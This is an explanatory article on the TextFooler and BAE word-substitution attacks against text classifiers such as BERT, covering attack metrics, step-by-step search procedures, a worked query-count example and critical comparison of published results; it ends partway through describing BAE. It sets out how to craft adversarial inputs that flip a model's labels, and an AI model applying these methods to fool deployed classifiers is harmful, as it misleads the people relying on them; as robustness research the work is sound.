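# TextFooler and BAE as baseline attacks on text classifiers, and how their success rates are compared

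## Word-level attacks before 2019 and the metrics used to judge them

TextFooler and BAE are methods for making a text classifier fail by changing a few words of its input. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces influential words with near-synonyms. In 2020, Garg and Ramakrishnan introduced BAE (BERT-based Adversarial Examples), which gets its new words from a language model. Both have become standard baselines. Researchers who propose a new attack or defence run one or both and report how often the classifier fails. These results are harder to compare than they look, partly because of the metrics, which developed in a few papers from 2018 and 2019.

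A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or one of four topics for a news item. Most classifiers compute a probability P(y | x) for each label y given the text x, and output the label with the highest probability, written F(x). *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ParallelDots, a commercial service whose sentiment classifier returned three numbers (positive, neutral, negative) that sum to 1.

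An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, give an example from textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given a sentence about a runner in purple who strives for the finish line, their classifier judged with 86% confidence that "A runner wants to head for the finish line" follows. When "racer" replaced "runner" in the second sentence, the classifier labelled the pair a contradiction with 43% confidence, which can be the highest score when there are three labels.

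The idea of an adversarial example came from image recognition. An altered copy x' of an image x counts as adversarial if the classifier mislabels it and the distance between x and x' stays below some small number ε, chosen so that nobody can see the difference. This definition does not suit text. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot shift each one slightly in the direction that the classifier's gradient indicates, as one does with pixels. Readers can also always tell two different sequences of words apart, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*.

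Attackers therefore needed a criterion other than invisibility. Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, replaced the single distance with a list of constraints, each with its own bound. Jin and colleagues required that F(x') ≠ F(x) and that a similarity function Sim(x', x) be at least ε. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, kept the formula used for images, with a sum of the differences between old and new words. Those differences are undefined until the words are assigned numerical values, and their algorithm never computes the sum.

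Morris and colleagues later sorted the constraints in use into four kinds: meaning, grammar, overlap of characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They illustrate these with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning. Changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning and the grammar but would make a reader suspicious.

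An attack's search space is the set of all changed texts that it can produce and its constraints accept. Even with strict constraints, this space can be enormous. If each word in a 20-word text can either stay or be replaced by one of eight acceptable substitutes, the text has 9^20 versions, or about 12 billion billion. That is too many to test, so every attack needs a search method, a procedure for choosing which versions to try and in what order.

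In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients to guide the search. The attacks discussed here mostly assume the soft-label black-box setting, where the attacker can submit texts and read the returned probabilities but does not know the parameters, gradients or training data. A customer of a commercial classification service is in roughly this position. The probabilities let the attacker detect progress that the label alone would not reveal. For example, a substitution that lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.80 does not change the predicted label, but it brings the attack closer to success.

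### Sources of substitutes and a test for meaning

Many attacks look for substitutes among word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector with several hundred dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts lie close together, and these include antonyms. Li and colleagues found "better" among the nearest neighbours of "worst", a swap that would reverse the meaning of a review. Counter-fitted embeddings, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, adjust ordinary word vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. This does not help with words that have several senses, since each word still has a single vector. Kuleshov and colleagues list sensible neighbours for "delicious" (yummy, scrumptious, tasty), but their neighbours for "bad" include inclement, naughty and rotten. Each of these is a synonym of "bad" in some context, but "inclement" cannot replace it in a film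 review.

The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) is a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Researchers use the angle between two such vectors to estimate how similar the sentences are in meaning, and attacks reject a changed text if the angle between its vector and the original's is too large. The estimate is decent but inexact. Morris and colleagues report that on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs rated for similarity, USE scores have a correlation of 0.782 with the human ratings, compared with 0.865 for a version of BERT trained for that purpose.

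BERT, released in 2018, is a masked language model, trained largely by predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. An attacker can hide a word of the text and use the model's top predictions as candidate substitutes. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) credits this approach with substitutes that fit their context and are seldom rare words. It is slower than looking up neighbours, because the attacker cannot store a word's substitutes and reuse them in another text. A more basic limitation is that a word can fit the gap but change the meaning, as "terrible" fits "the acting was ..." as well as "superb" does. BERT can also be trained further on labelled texts to become a classifier, and it is then often the target model, the classifier under attack.

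### The attacks of 2018 and 2019

Kuleshov and colleagues' attack replaces words greedily. At each step it tries every one-word change that satisfies the constraints, with up to 15 counter-fitted neighbours per word, and keeps the one that most raises the score of the wrong label. It stops when that score reaches 0.7 or when half the words have been replaced. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the attack reduced the accuracy of an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes a text word by word) from 95.3% to 24.0%. Random substitutions from the same candidates left accuracy at 94.5%, so the drop came from the choice of words rather than from odd synonyms alone. A single replacement in a 20-word text can take 300 calls to the target model.

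Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered versions of a text. For up to 20 rounds, it combines pairs of them at random, favouring those with the highest probability of the wrong label. It then replaces one more word in each combination with one of its counter-fitted neighbours, after a language model has discarded those that do not fit the context. On IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews, the attack succeeded on 97% of the texts it tried and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the substitutions greedily, without combining versions, succeeded on 52%.

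TextBugger, the attack of Li and colleagues, is only partly a word-level method. It has five ways of changing a word, and four of them are misspellings of some kind, such as a space inserted into the word or a zero in place of the letter o. Its lasting contribution was a cheap way to decide where to strike. In the black-box version the attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

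importance of word i = P(y | x) − P(y | x without word i)

Ranking the words by importance takes about one call per word, and the attack then changes them in order, starting with the most important. It abandons a text once the USE similarity to the original drops to 0.8. Against Amazon's sentiment service, it succeeded on every IMDB review while changing 1.2% of the words. The white-box version had a success rate of 86.7% against an IMDB LSTM, which Jin and colleagues later compared with their own black-box result.

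Probability Weighted Word Saliency (PWWS), from Ren and colleagues, appeared at a conference in the summer of 2019, the same year as TextFooler, whose paper does not compare the two attacks. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, and swaps names for other names of the same type. It orders the replacements by combining how far the probability of the correct label falls when the word becomes an unknown token with how far it falls when the word is replaced by the best available substitute. An important word with no damaging synonym therefore ranks lower. PWWS reduced an IMDB classifier's accuracy from 84.86% to 2.00% by replacing 3.38% of the words. On AG's News, a set of news items in four topics, it reduced a convolutional network's accuracy only from 90.56% to 56.72%.

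### Six metrics

Suppose the target model correctly labels C of N test texts before any attack. Suppose also that the attack finds an accepted, label-changing alteration for S of those C texts, and that the texts the model already mislabeled stay mislabeled. Let u and v be the USE vectors of an original text and its altered version.

| Metric | Formula | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | C / N | (measured before the attack) |
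| After-attack accuracy | (C − S) / N | lower |
| Attack success rate | S / C | higher |
| Perturbed-word percentage | changed words / words in the text, averaged over texts | lower |
| Query count | calls to the target model / texts attacked | lower |
| USE similarity | (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), averaged over texts | higher |

For someone testing a defence, higher query counts and more changed words in the table are better results, because they show that the defence has made the attack harder, even where the attack still succeeds.

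Clean accuracy does not measure robustness, but the other accuracy figures are hard to interpret without it. After-attack accuracy counts both the errors caused by the attack and those the model was already making. The attack success rate excludes the existing errors, so it does not show how accurate the model was before the attack. Neither figure measures the quality of the altered texts beyond whether they met constraints that the attacker chose. Alzantot and colleagues capped changes at 20% of the words on IMDB and noted that a higher cap would raise the success rate but lower the quality. Kuleshov and colleagues chose their settings by hand to strike a reasonable balance between attack strength and coherence.

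The perturbed-word percentage counts every changed word equally, regardless of how much the change alters the meaning. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes one word in eight, the same share as a harmless synonym would. The percentage also depends on how it is averaged across texts. If an attack changes 2 words of a 10-word text and 5 of a 100-word text, the mean of the two percentages is 12.5%, while the pooled figure, 7 words out of 110, is 6.4%. Ren and colleagues' description of their rate suggests the pooled version.

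Query counts include only calls to the target model, so they omit the time an attack spends running USE or its own language model. Failed attacks often use many queries because they work through their whole list before stopping, so leaving them out lowers the average.

One weakness of USE similarity as a metric is that many attacks also use it as a constraint. TextBugger accepts only texts that score above 0.8, so its average cannot fall below 0.8, regardless of how readers would judge the texts. Length also affects the score. Jin and colleagues found it more stable for texts of more than ten words, and Li and colleagues found that in long reviews it did not fall as more words were changed. A score of 0.85 on a one-line review is therefore probably not comparable to the same score on a full page.

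### One run, several success rates

The figure reported for an attack's success depends on which texts are counted. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR, a dataset of single-sentence film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5%. They tested on 1,000 texts, so BERT classified 860 correctly before the attack and 115 after it. The attack flipped the other 745, which lowered accuracy by 74.5 points. Its success rate is 86.6% (745 / 860) among the texts BERT first classified correctly. BERT's error rate after the attack is 88.5% over all 1,000 texts, but that includes 140 texts it misclassified before the attack.

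A paper could print any of these three numbers under the word "success". Morris and colleagues give 86.6% for TextFooler on MR, which is the share among correctly classified texts, and that is the meaning of attack success rate from here on. Ren and colleagues describe their results as reductions in accuracy, in points. The same arithmetic applied to two of the earlier attacks gives:

| Attack, target model, dataset | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Drop in points | Attack success rate | Error rate over all texts |
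|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT, MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 74.5 | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| Greedy replacement, LSTM, Yelp | 95.3% | 24.0% | 71.3 | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| PWWS, convolutional network, AG's News | 90.6% | 56.7% | 33.8 | 37.4% | 43.3% |

The drop in accuracy, in percentage points, equals the success rate multiplied by clean accuracy. The error rate under attack exceeds the success rate by (1 − clean accuracy) × (1 − success rate), so the gap is small when the attack is strong and larger when it is weak. An attack that flipped only 10% of BERT's correct answers on MR would leave an error rate of 22.6%. Mistaking that for the success rate would make the attack look more than twice as effective as it was.

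The choice of sample also affects the metrics. Alzantot and colleagues drew only correctly classified texts, so that the target model's own mistakes would not affect the result. Clean accuracy on such a sample is 100% by construction, so the accuracy drop, the success rate and the error rate are equal. After-attack accuracy also changes. Removing the 140 misclassified texts from the TextFooler run on MR would raise it from 11.5% to 13.4% (115 / 860). Some attack software skips misclassified texts automatically, so they can be excluded without anyone having decided to do so.

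A paper's stated formula may not show how its success rates were calculated. Jin and colleagues define the success rate as wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples, which sounds like an error rate. On SNLI, an entailment dataset, their attack reduced a model's accuracy from 84.3% to 3.5%. The error rate would be 96.5%, but they report a success rate of 95.8%, which is consistent with dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy. They also report 74.8% for the greedy attack of Kuleshov and colleagues, which is consistent with the same calculation on the Yelp accuracies.

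### Averages over different texts

Papers usually average perturbed-word percentage and USE similarity over successful attacks only, because a failed attack has no adversarial example to measure. But two attacks rarely succeed on the same set of texts, so their averages are hard to compare directly, whatever formula is used.

Suppose attack A breaks 500 texts by changing 10% of the words in each. Attack B breaks the same 500 by changing 8% of the words in each, and also breaks 300 harder texts by changing 20%. A's average is 10% and B's is 12.5%, so B looks worse, even though it changed fewer words in every text that A broke and broke 300 more. Average USE similarity would be misleading in the same way, because harder texts need more substitutions and so tend to end up less similar to the original.

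A cap on changes has a similar effect. Alzantot and colleagues limit changes to 20% of the words, so a review that needs a quarter of its words replaced counts as a failure and drops out of the average, which cannot exceed 20%. An attack without the cap would count the same review as a success, and its average would rise. Jin and colleagues define the percentage for a single text but do not state whether the average includes failed attacks, so the basis of their 16.7% for BERT on MR is uncertain. One could compare two attacks on only the texts that both break, but that requires results for each text, which a table of averages does not contain.

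## TextFooler, 2019: replacing important words with near-synonyms

TextFooler combines parts of several earlier attacks. It ranks words by deleting them one at a time, as TextBugger does. It takes its substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, as do the greedy attack of Kuleshov and colleagues and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. It adds a part-of-speech filter and does not limit how many words it can change.

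Jin and colleagues wanted the altered texts to meet three requirements besides fooling the classifier. Human readers should give them the same label as the originals, the meaning should stay the same, and the English should be natural and grammatical. A program cannot check any of these directly, so the algorithm uses the distance between word vectors, a part-of-speech tagger and USE similarity as proxies.

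### Ranking the words

The attack starts with a text x that the target model correctly labels y. It deletes each word in turn and queries the model with what remains. The importance score of word i has two cases:

- If the label is still y: P(y | x) − P(y | x without word i)
- If the label changes to z: [P(y | x) − P(y | x without word i)] + [P(z | x without word i) − P(z | x)]

The first case is TextBugger's formula. The second adds the rise in the probability of the new label.

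For a classifier with two labels, the second case never affects the ranking. One probability rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so the score in that case is twice the fall, and a deletion that flips the label always causes a larger fall than one that does not. With more labels, the order can change. Suppose a news classifier with four topics gives the correct topic 0.50 and a second topic 0.30. Deleting one word lowers the correct topic to 0.30 and raises the second to 0.35. The label flips, so the word scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Deleting a different word lowers the correct topic to 0.27 but leaves the other three at 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24. The label stays the same, so this word scores 0.23 and ranks lower, even though deleting it lowered the correct topic's probability more.

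*TextFool*, an earlier draft of the TextFooler paper by Jin, Jin and colleagues, describes a slightly different word-importance score, computed by replacing each word with an "unknown" token instead of deleting it. But nearly all the automatic results in the two versions are identical to the last decimal place, so one of the two descriptions probably does not match the experiments.

After scoring every word, the attack removes stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "when" and "none", from the scored list. The stop-word lists come from two standard language-processing libraries, NLTK and spaCy. Jin and colleagues say this step is meant to preserve grammar. It also protects meaning to some extent, because the stop-word list in the released code includes "not", "no" and "never", which the attack could otherwise replace.

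### Choosing a replacement

The attack then works through the remaining words, from the most important down. For each word it does the following:

1. It finds the 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, keeping only those whose cosine similarity to the word is above 0.7.
2. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that leave the USE similarity at or below a threshold ε.
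4. It queries the target model with each version that survives.
5. If any version flips the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original text and stops.
6. If none does, it keeps the version with the lowest probability of the correct label, provided this is lower than before, and moves to the next word.

If the list runs out before the label flips, the attack has failed.

Jin and colleagues chose the values 50 and 0.7 by trial to balance variety and closeness of meaning. The released code uses 0.5 instead of 0.7, according to the documentation of TextAttack, a software library that implements published attacks. The paper gives no value for ε.

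Steps 5 and 6 apply different criteria. Until the label flips, the attack picks the acceptable candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label, even if another is much closer in meaning. It chooses by similarity only for the last word it changes, where it picks the closest match among the candidates that flip the label.

The search also takes little computation because the attack computes the ranking only once, on the unaltered text, and considers each word only once. It cannot undo a replacement that later turns out to be unnecessary. It may also miss a combination of substitutes that would flip the label with fewer changes, or that would flip it where TextFooler fails.

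### How small changes can accumulate

Jin and colleagues describe step 3 inconsistently. In their prose, they compare each candidate version with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the current text, which already contains the earlier replacements. TextAttack also uses the current text. The pseudocode uses the original only in step 5, to choose among candidates that have already passed.

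Under the pseudocode, a text can drift far from the original even though every step passes the similarity threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the attack replaces four words, with each new version having a USE similarity of 0.95 to the one before. If each change moves the sentence vector in a direction unrelated to the others, the similarities multiply, and the final text has a similarity to the original of about 0.81 (0.95^4), well below the threshold. In the extreme case where all four changes move the vector in the same direction, the angles add up. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18.2 degrees, so four changes make 72.8 degrees, a similarity of 0.30.

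This is most likely to matter for texts that need many replacements. It also means that the finished text's similarity to the original can fall below ε, which could not happen if the attack always compared with the original.

### A worked example and its query count

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the review "a funny and touching film" positive with probability 0.92. All the probabilities, similarities and lists of neighbours in this example are invented.

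| Deleted word | P(positive) without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| funny | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| and | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| touching | 0.41 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.04 |

Without "touching", the classifier labels the review negative, so the second case of the formula applies. Removing the stop words "a" and "and" leaves "touching", "funny" and "film", in that order.

Suppose the neighbours of "touching" are "moving", "poignant", "affecting", "tactile" and "touch". The part-of-speech filter removes "touch", and the similarity check removes "tactile". The attack queries the classifier with the other three, and the classifier's confidence in the original label is 0.90 for "moving", 0.93 for "poignant" and 0.66 for "affecting". None flips the label, so the attack keeps "affecting", which gives the lowest confidence, and moves on to the next word.

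For "funny", the similarity check removes "weird" and leaves three candidates. With "affecting" already in the text, the probability of a positive label is 0.58 with "amusing", 0.47 with "humorous" and 0.38 with "comical". Both "humorous" and "comical" flip the label. "Comical" lowers the probability more, but "humorous" keeps the text more similar to the original (0.91 compared with 0.88), so TextFooler chooses "humorous". The classifier labels the result, "a humorous and affecting film", negative, so the attack stops without trying to replace "film".

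The attack used 1 query for the original, 5 for the deletions and 3 for the candidates at each of two words, or 12 in all. It changed 2 words of 5, which is 40%. In general:

queries = 1 + number of words + surviving candidates at every word visited

The prose and the pseudocode differ here too. The prose describes a query for every candidate that passes the part-of-speech filter, before the similarity check. On that reading, "tactile" and "weird" would also need a query each, for a total of 14.

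Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 queries against BERT on MR, where texts average 20 words. Testing the original text and the deletions takes about 21 of these, which leaves about 145 for testing candidates. The attack changed 16.7% of the words, or roughly three per text. Each word has at most 50 candidates, so 145 queries cover the candidates for at least three words, and probably more, because the filters remove some candidates and the attack also tries words that it leaves unchanged. The greedy attack of Kuleshov and colleagues can use more queries than that on a single replacement.

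The deletions alone require many queries in long texts. On IMDB, where texts average 215 words, they account for about two fifths of the 524 queries that TextFooler needs against a convolutional network. The number of queries still grows more slowly than text length. The attack used 8.3 queries per word against BERT on MR and 5.0 per word on a set of news articles averaging 885 words.

### Results on five datasets

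Jin and colleagues tested the attack on five classification datasets: MR, IMDB, Yelp, AG's News and Fake News. The last comes from a competition to tell false news articles from real ones. They drew 1,000 texts at random from each test set.

The TextFooler paper trained three target models for each dataset. WordCNN is a convolutional network that processes windows of three, four and five words. WordLSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions. The third model is the smaller standard version of BERT, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters. The results are for classifiers that were current in 2019.

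| Dataset | Target model | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Perturbed words | USE similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | WordCNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 96.4% | 14.3% | 0.68 | 123 |
| MR | WordLSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 96.2% | 14.9% | 0.67 | 126 |
| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | WordCNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 100% | 3.5% | 0.89 | 524 |
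| IMDB | WordLSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 5.1% | 0.87 | 666 |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | WordCNN | 93.8% | 1.1% | 98.8% | 8.3% | 0.82 | 487 |
| Yelp | WordLSTM | 96.0% | 2.1% | 97.8% | 10.6% | 0.79 | 629 |
| Yelp | BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG's News | WordCNN | 91.5% | 1.5% | 98.4% | 15.2% | 0.76 | 228 |
| AG's News | WordLSTM | 91.3% | 3.8% | 95.8% | 18.6% | 0.63 | 273 |
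| AG's News | BERT | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake News | WordCNN | 96.7% | 15.9% | 83.6% | 11.0% | 0.82 | 3,367 |
| Fake News | WordLSTM | 94.0% | 16.4% | 82.6% | 10.1% | 0.80 | 3,343 |
| Fake News | BERT | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

The success rates in the table follow from the two accuracies, and the other columns are as published.

On every dataset, BERT was the most resistant model, and the attack needed more queries and more word changes to fool it. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. This conclusion rests mainly on BERT, which was also the most accurate model. The pattern is weaker between the other two models. On AG's News and Fake News, WordLSTM was slightly less accurate than WordCNN before the attack and slightly more accurate after it.

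The percentages of changed words correspond to different word counts because the texts differ in length. A change of 16.7% in an MR sentence is about three words. The 6.1% for BERT on IMDB is about 13 words in a review of average length, and the 11.7% on Fake News is about a hundred words in an article. On AG's News, the attack replaced more than a fifth of the words to fool BERT, and the average USE similarity fell to 0.57.

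Fake News was the hardest dataset to attack. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real article fake and much harder to do the reverse, but did not report the two success rates separately.

A few of the published figures are inconsistent. All three Fake News models have an accuracy of 99.9% on the full test set of about 2,000 articles, which allows only two or three mistakes, but WordCNN's 96.7% on the 1,000 sampled articles implies 33. The two figures cannot describe the same model on the same articles in the same form. For BERT on Yelp, the paper's text says accuracy fell from 95.6% to 6.8%, while its table gives 97.0% and 6.6%. The figures in the text match the table in the draft, so they are probably left over from it. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main result, but they could confuse someone trying to reproduce it exactly.

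The USE similarities add less information than they seem to. Jin and colleagues report that a straight line relating similarity to the percentage of changed words explains 94% of the variation in similarity on the classification datasets. They take this to mean that both are good measures of how much a text has changed. A line fitted to the 15 rows above gives about 92%, so their figure probably also comes from averages. If so, it is equally good evidence that average USE similarity mostly reflects how many words the attack changed, regardless of how good the substitutes were.

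The attack was also effective on textual entailment, where it changes only the second sentence of each pair. On SNLI, whose second sentences average eight words, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% with 60 queries, changing 18.5% of the words. The average similarity was only 0.45, though the measure is less stable for short texts. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from several genres, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6%.

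### Transfer and retraining

An attacker who cannot query a model could try texts that fooled a different one. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving each model the altered texts that had fooled the others. This mostly failed on IMDB, where BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled WordCNN, and the lowest accuracy for any pair of models was 74.9%. On SNLI, accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 67.7%. The success of most altered IMDB reviews therefore depended on something particular to one model, and an attacker would still need access to that model's probabilities to get results like those in the table.

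Jin et al. also used the attack to create training data. They added altered texts that had fooled BERT, with their correct labels, to the MR and SNLI training sets and retrained the model. After-attack accuracy rose modestly, from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, and the attack had to change more words. The results don't include the retrained models' accuracy on unaltered text, so readers can't calculate the attack's success rates against them or tell whether the extra training reduced that accuracy.

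### Removing the ranking or the similarity check

To measure how much the importance ranking helps, Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random, keeping the percentage of changed words the same.

| Dataset, with BERT as target model | Clean accuracy | After attack, ranked words | After attack, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
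| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

On MR the success rate falls from 86.6% to 20.6%, so the ranking matters when the number of changes is fixed. TextFooler has no such limit, and we can't tell from this experiment how often an attack in random order would succeed if it could keep replacing words until the label flipped. It would presumably succeed more often than 20.6% but change many more words.

Removing the USE check had a much smaller effect. The target model is again BERT, and each cell gives the result with the check, then without it.

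| Dataset | After-attack accuracy | Perturbed words | USE similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% → 6.2% | 16.7% → 14.8% | 0.65 → 0.58 | 166 → 131 |
| IMDB | 13.6% → 11.2% | 6.1% → 4.0% | 0.86 → 0.82 | 1,134 → 884 |
| SNLI | 4.0% → 3.6% | 18.5% → 18.3% | 0.45 → 0.44 | 60 → 57 |
| MultiNLI | 9.6% → 7.9% | 15.2% → 14.5% | 0.57 → 0.56 | 78 → 70 |

Without the check, the attack has more candidates for each word, so it tends to flip the label with fewer word changes and fewer queries. On SNLI the results barely differ, which suggests the check rejected few useful candidates there.

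Jin and colleagues' examples make the check look more valuable than these averages do. Without it, the attack turned "their computer animated faces are very expressive" into a sentence ending in "very diction". With it, the ending was "very affective", but the attack also changed "faces" to "face", which made the sentence ungrammatical. In another review, "melrose place" became "melrose mise" without the check and "melrose spot" with it. Both replacements lose the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*, although "spot" is a reasonable synonym for "place".

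### Human ratings

Jin and colleagues had people evaluate 100 altered texts from MR that targeted WordLSTM and 100 from SNLI that targeted BERT. The raters scored grammar from 1 to 5 without knowing which texts had been altered, assigned labels to a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, and judged whether each altered text was similar in meaning to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). Two university-educated native English speakers completed each task.

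The draft reports the same exercise with considerably worse results.

| Measure | MR, draft | MR, published | SNLI, draft | SNLI, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, original texts | 4.22 | 4.22 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Grammar, altered texts | 3.31 | 4.01 | 3.91 | 4.27 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

In the published version, the judges gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. The draft has 72% for SNLI, and for MR it has 85% in the text and 83% in a table.

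The published paper does not explain the improvement. The drop in grammar score on MR shrank from 0.91 points to 0.21, but the automatic results for both settings and the grammar scores for the original texts are the same in the two versions. Jin and colleagues may have drawn a new sample of altered texts, found new judges, or changed the attack in a way that the automatic results do not reflect. This calls for caution about the published ratings and about using the automatic metrics in place of human judgement.

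Even by the better figures, some of the attack's successes are doubtful. If readers give an altered text a different label from the original, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. This could apply to up to 8% of the MR examples and 15% of the SNLI ones, although readers would disagree about some unaltered texts too. In the draft, the judges matched the official label on only 68% of the original SNLI pairs and 51% of the altered ones.

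The ratings also cover only short texts. Nobody rated the AG's News items where the attack replaced more than a fifth of the words, or the Fake News articles where it replaced about a hundred. Later human studies, with other texts and raters, were less favourable to TextFooler.

### Where the substitutions go wrong

One of the published examples is a negative review that WordLSTM labels positive after three substitutions. The original is "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". A reader would still take the review as negative, as the attack requires, but the new version is slightly milder because "engineered", unlike "contrived", is not usually a criticism in itself.

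A second example seems to have its original and attacked versions swapped. The text labelled as the original says that a film "cuts to the knot" of what it means to "face your scares", while the text labelled as the attack has "core" and "fears". The human reviewer surely wrote the idiomatic phrases. If so, the reviewer also wrote "the big metaphorical wave", which Jin and colleagues quote to show how smooth TextFooler's output is, and TextFooler changed it to "the overwhelming metaphorical wave".

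The draft has an error analysis that the conference version leaves out. In it, Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error:

- **Wrong sense.** "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". To show something can mean to prove it, and so can to testify, but not in this sentence. The verb form is wrong as well.
- **Broken grammar.** "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle", and "A boy is sitting still" became "A boy is sitting anymore".
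- **A change that matters for the task.** "A kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running. It does not entail that a girl is running, so after "girl" replaces "kid" the correct label is neutral.

The filters explain most of these swaps. Counter-fitted embeddings cannot separate a word's senses, and a part-of-speech check that only requires a verb will accept "testify" for "shows". The swap of "biking" for "motorcycle" should have failed the check described in the paper, but TextAttack's version would allow it because it lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

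The third kind of error is harder to filter out, because whether a substitution is harmless depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would rarely affect whether the review is positive. In an entailment pair, it can change the correct answer, and a correct prediction then counts as a successful attack. This may be one reason human agreement was lower on SNLI than on MR.

### Comparison with earlier attacks

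Jin and colleagues claim that TextFooler outperforms previous attacks, on the basis of the following figures.

| Dataset and target model | Attack | Attack success rate | Perturbed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | TextBugger | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Genetic attack (Alzantot and colleagues) | 97.0% | 14.7% |
| IMDB, LSTM | TextFooler | 99.7% | 5.1% |
| SNLI, InferSent | Genetic attack (Alzantot and colleagues) | 70.0% | 23.0% |
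| SNLI, InferSent | TextFooler | 95.8% | 18.0% |
| Yelp, LSTM | Greedy attack (Kuleshov and colleagues) | 74.8% | not given |
| Yelp, LSTM | TextFooler | 97.8% | 10.6% |

TextFooler has the highest success rate on each dataset and the lowest percentage of changed words wherever a comparison is possible. But the figures for the other attacks come from their own papers, which used separately trained target models and separately chosen test texts. Jin and colleagues say in the published paper that the attacks were tested on the same target model. In the draft, they call the comparison indirect because nobody had released trained target models for such tests, and say that only the architecture and the dataset were the same.

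Two LSTMs trained separately on IMDB could easily differ by the 2.7 points that separate TextFooler from the genetic attack. TextFooler's own success rate on IMDB ranges from 85.0% to 100% depending on the target model. The 25.8-point gap on SNLI is less likely to come from training differences alone.

TextFooler also had looser limits than the genetic and greedy attacks. It had no cap on the number of changed words, while they did, and it chose from up to 50 substitutes per word, compared with 15 for the greedy attack. The TextBugger figure is for the white-box version, so TextFooler did better with less information about the model. However, TextBugger also had to keep every text above a fixed similarity to the original.

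The difference in changed words on IMDB, 5.1% compared with 14.7%, is the most convincing result in the table, and it fits the ranking ablation's results on targeting important words first. The higher success rates are harder to attribute to the search method, because a more permissive set of substitutes would also raise them. In a later experiment that gave both attacks the same constraints, the genetic algorithm was the more successful search method.

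## BAE, 2020: replacing and inserting words proposed by a language model

TextFooler draws on the same list of substitutes for a word wherever the word appears, so a substitute may not fit the context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". An attack that relies on word vectors may replace "poor" with "broke", which is a synonym only when the subject is money, though "terrible" would fit much better. BAE therefore takes its candidates from BERT, which predicts words from the surrounding text.

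TextFooler checks the sentence with USE as well as comparing individual words, so Garg and Ramakrishnan overstate the contrast a little when they describe it as considering only word similarity. The USE check can reject "broke", but it cannot add "terrible" if the embeddings did not supply it.

### Replacing a word: BAE-R

BAE works in the soft-label black-box setting and has four modes. The simplest, BAE-R, only replaces words. It ranks the words by TextBugger's deletion score, without the extra term that TextFooler adds when a deletion changes the label. It then works through the words from the most important down:

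1. It hides the word behind a mask, a placeholder that tells BERT a word is missing.
2. It takes BERT's 50 most likely words for the gap.
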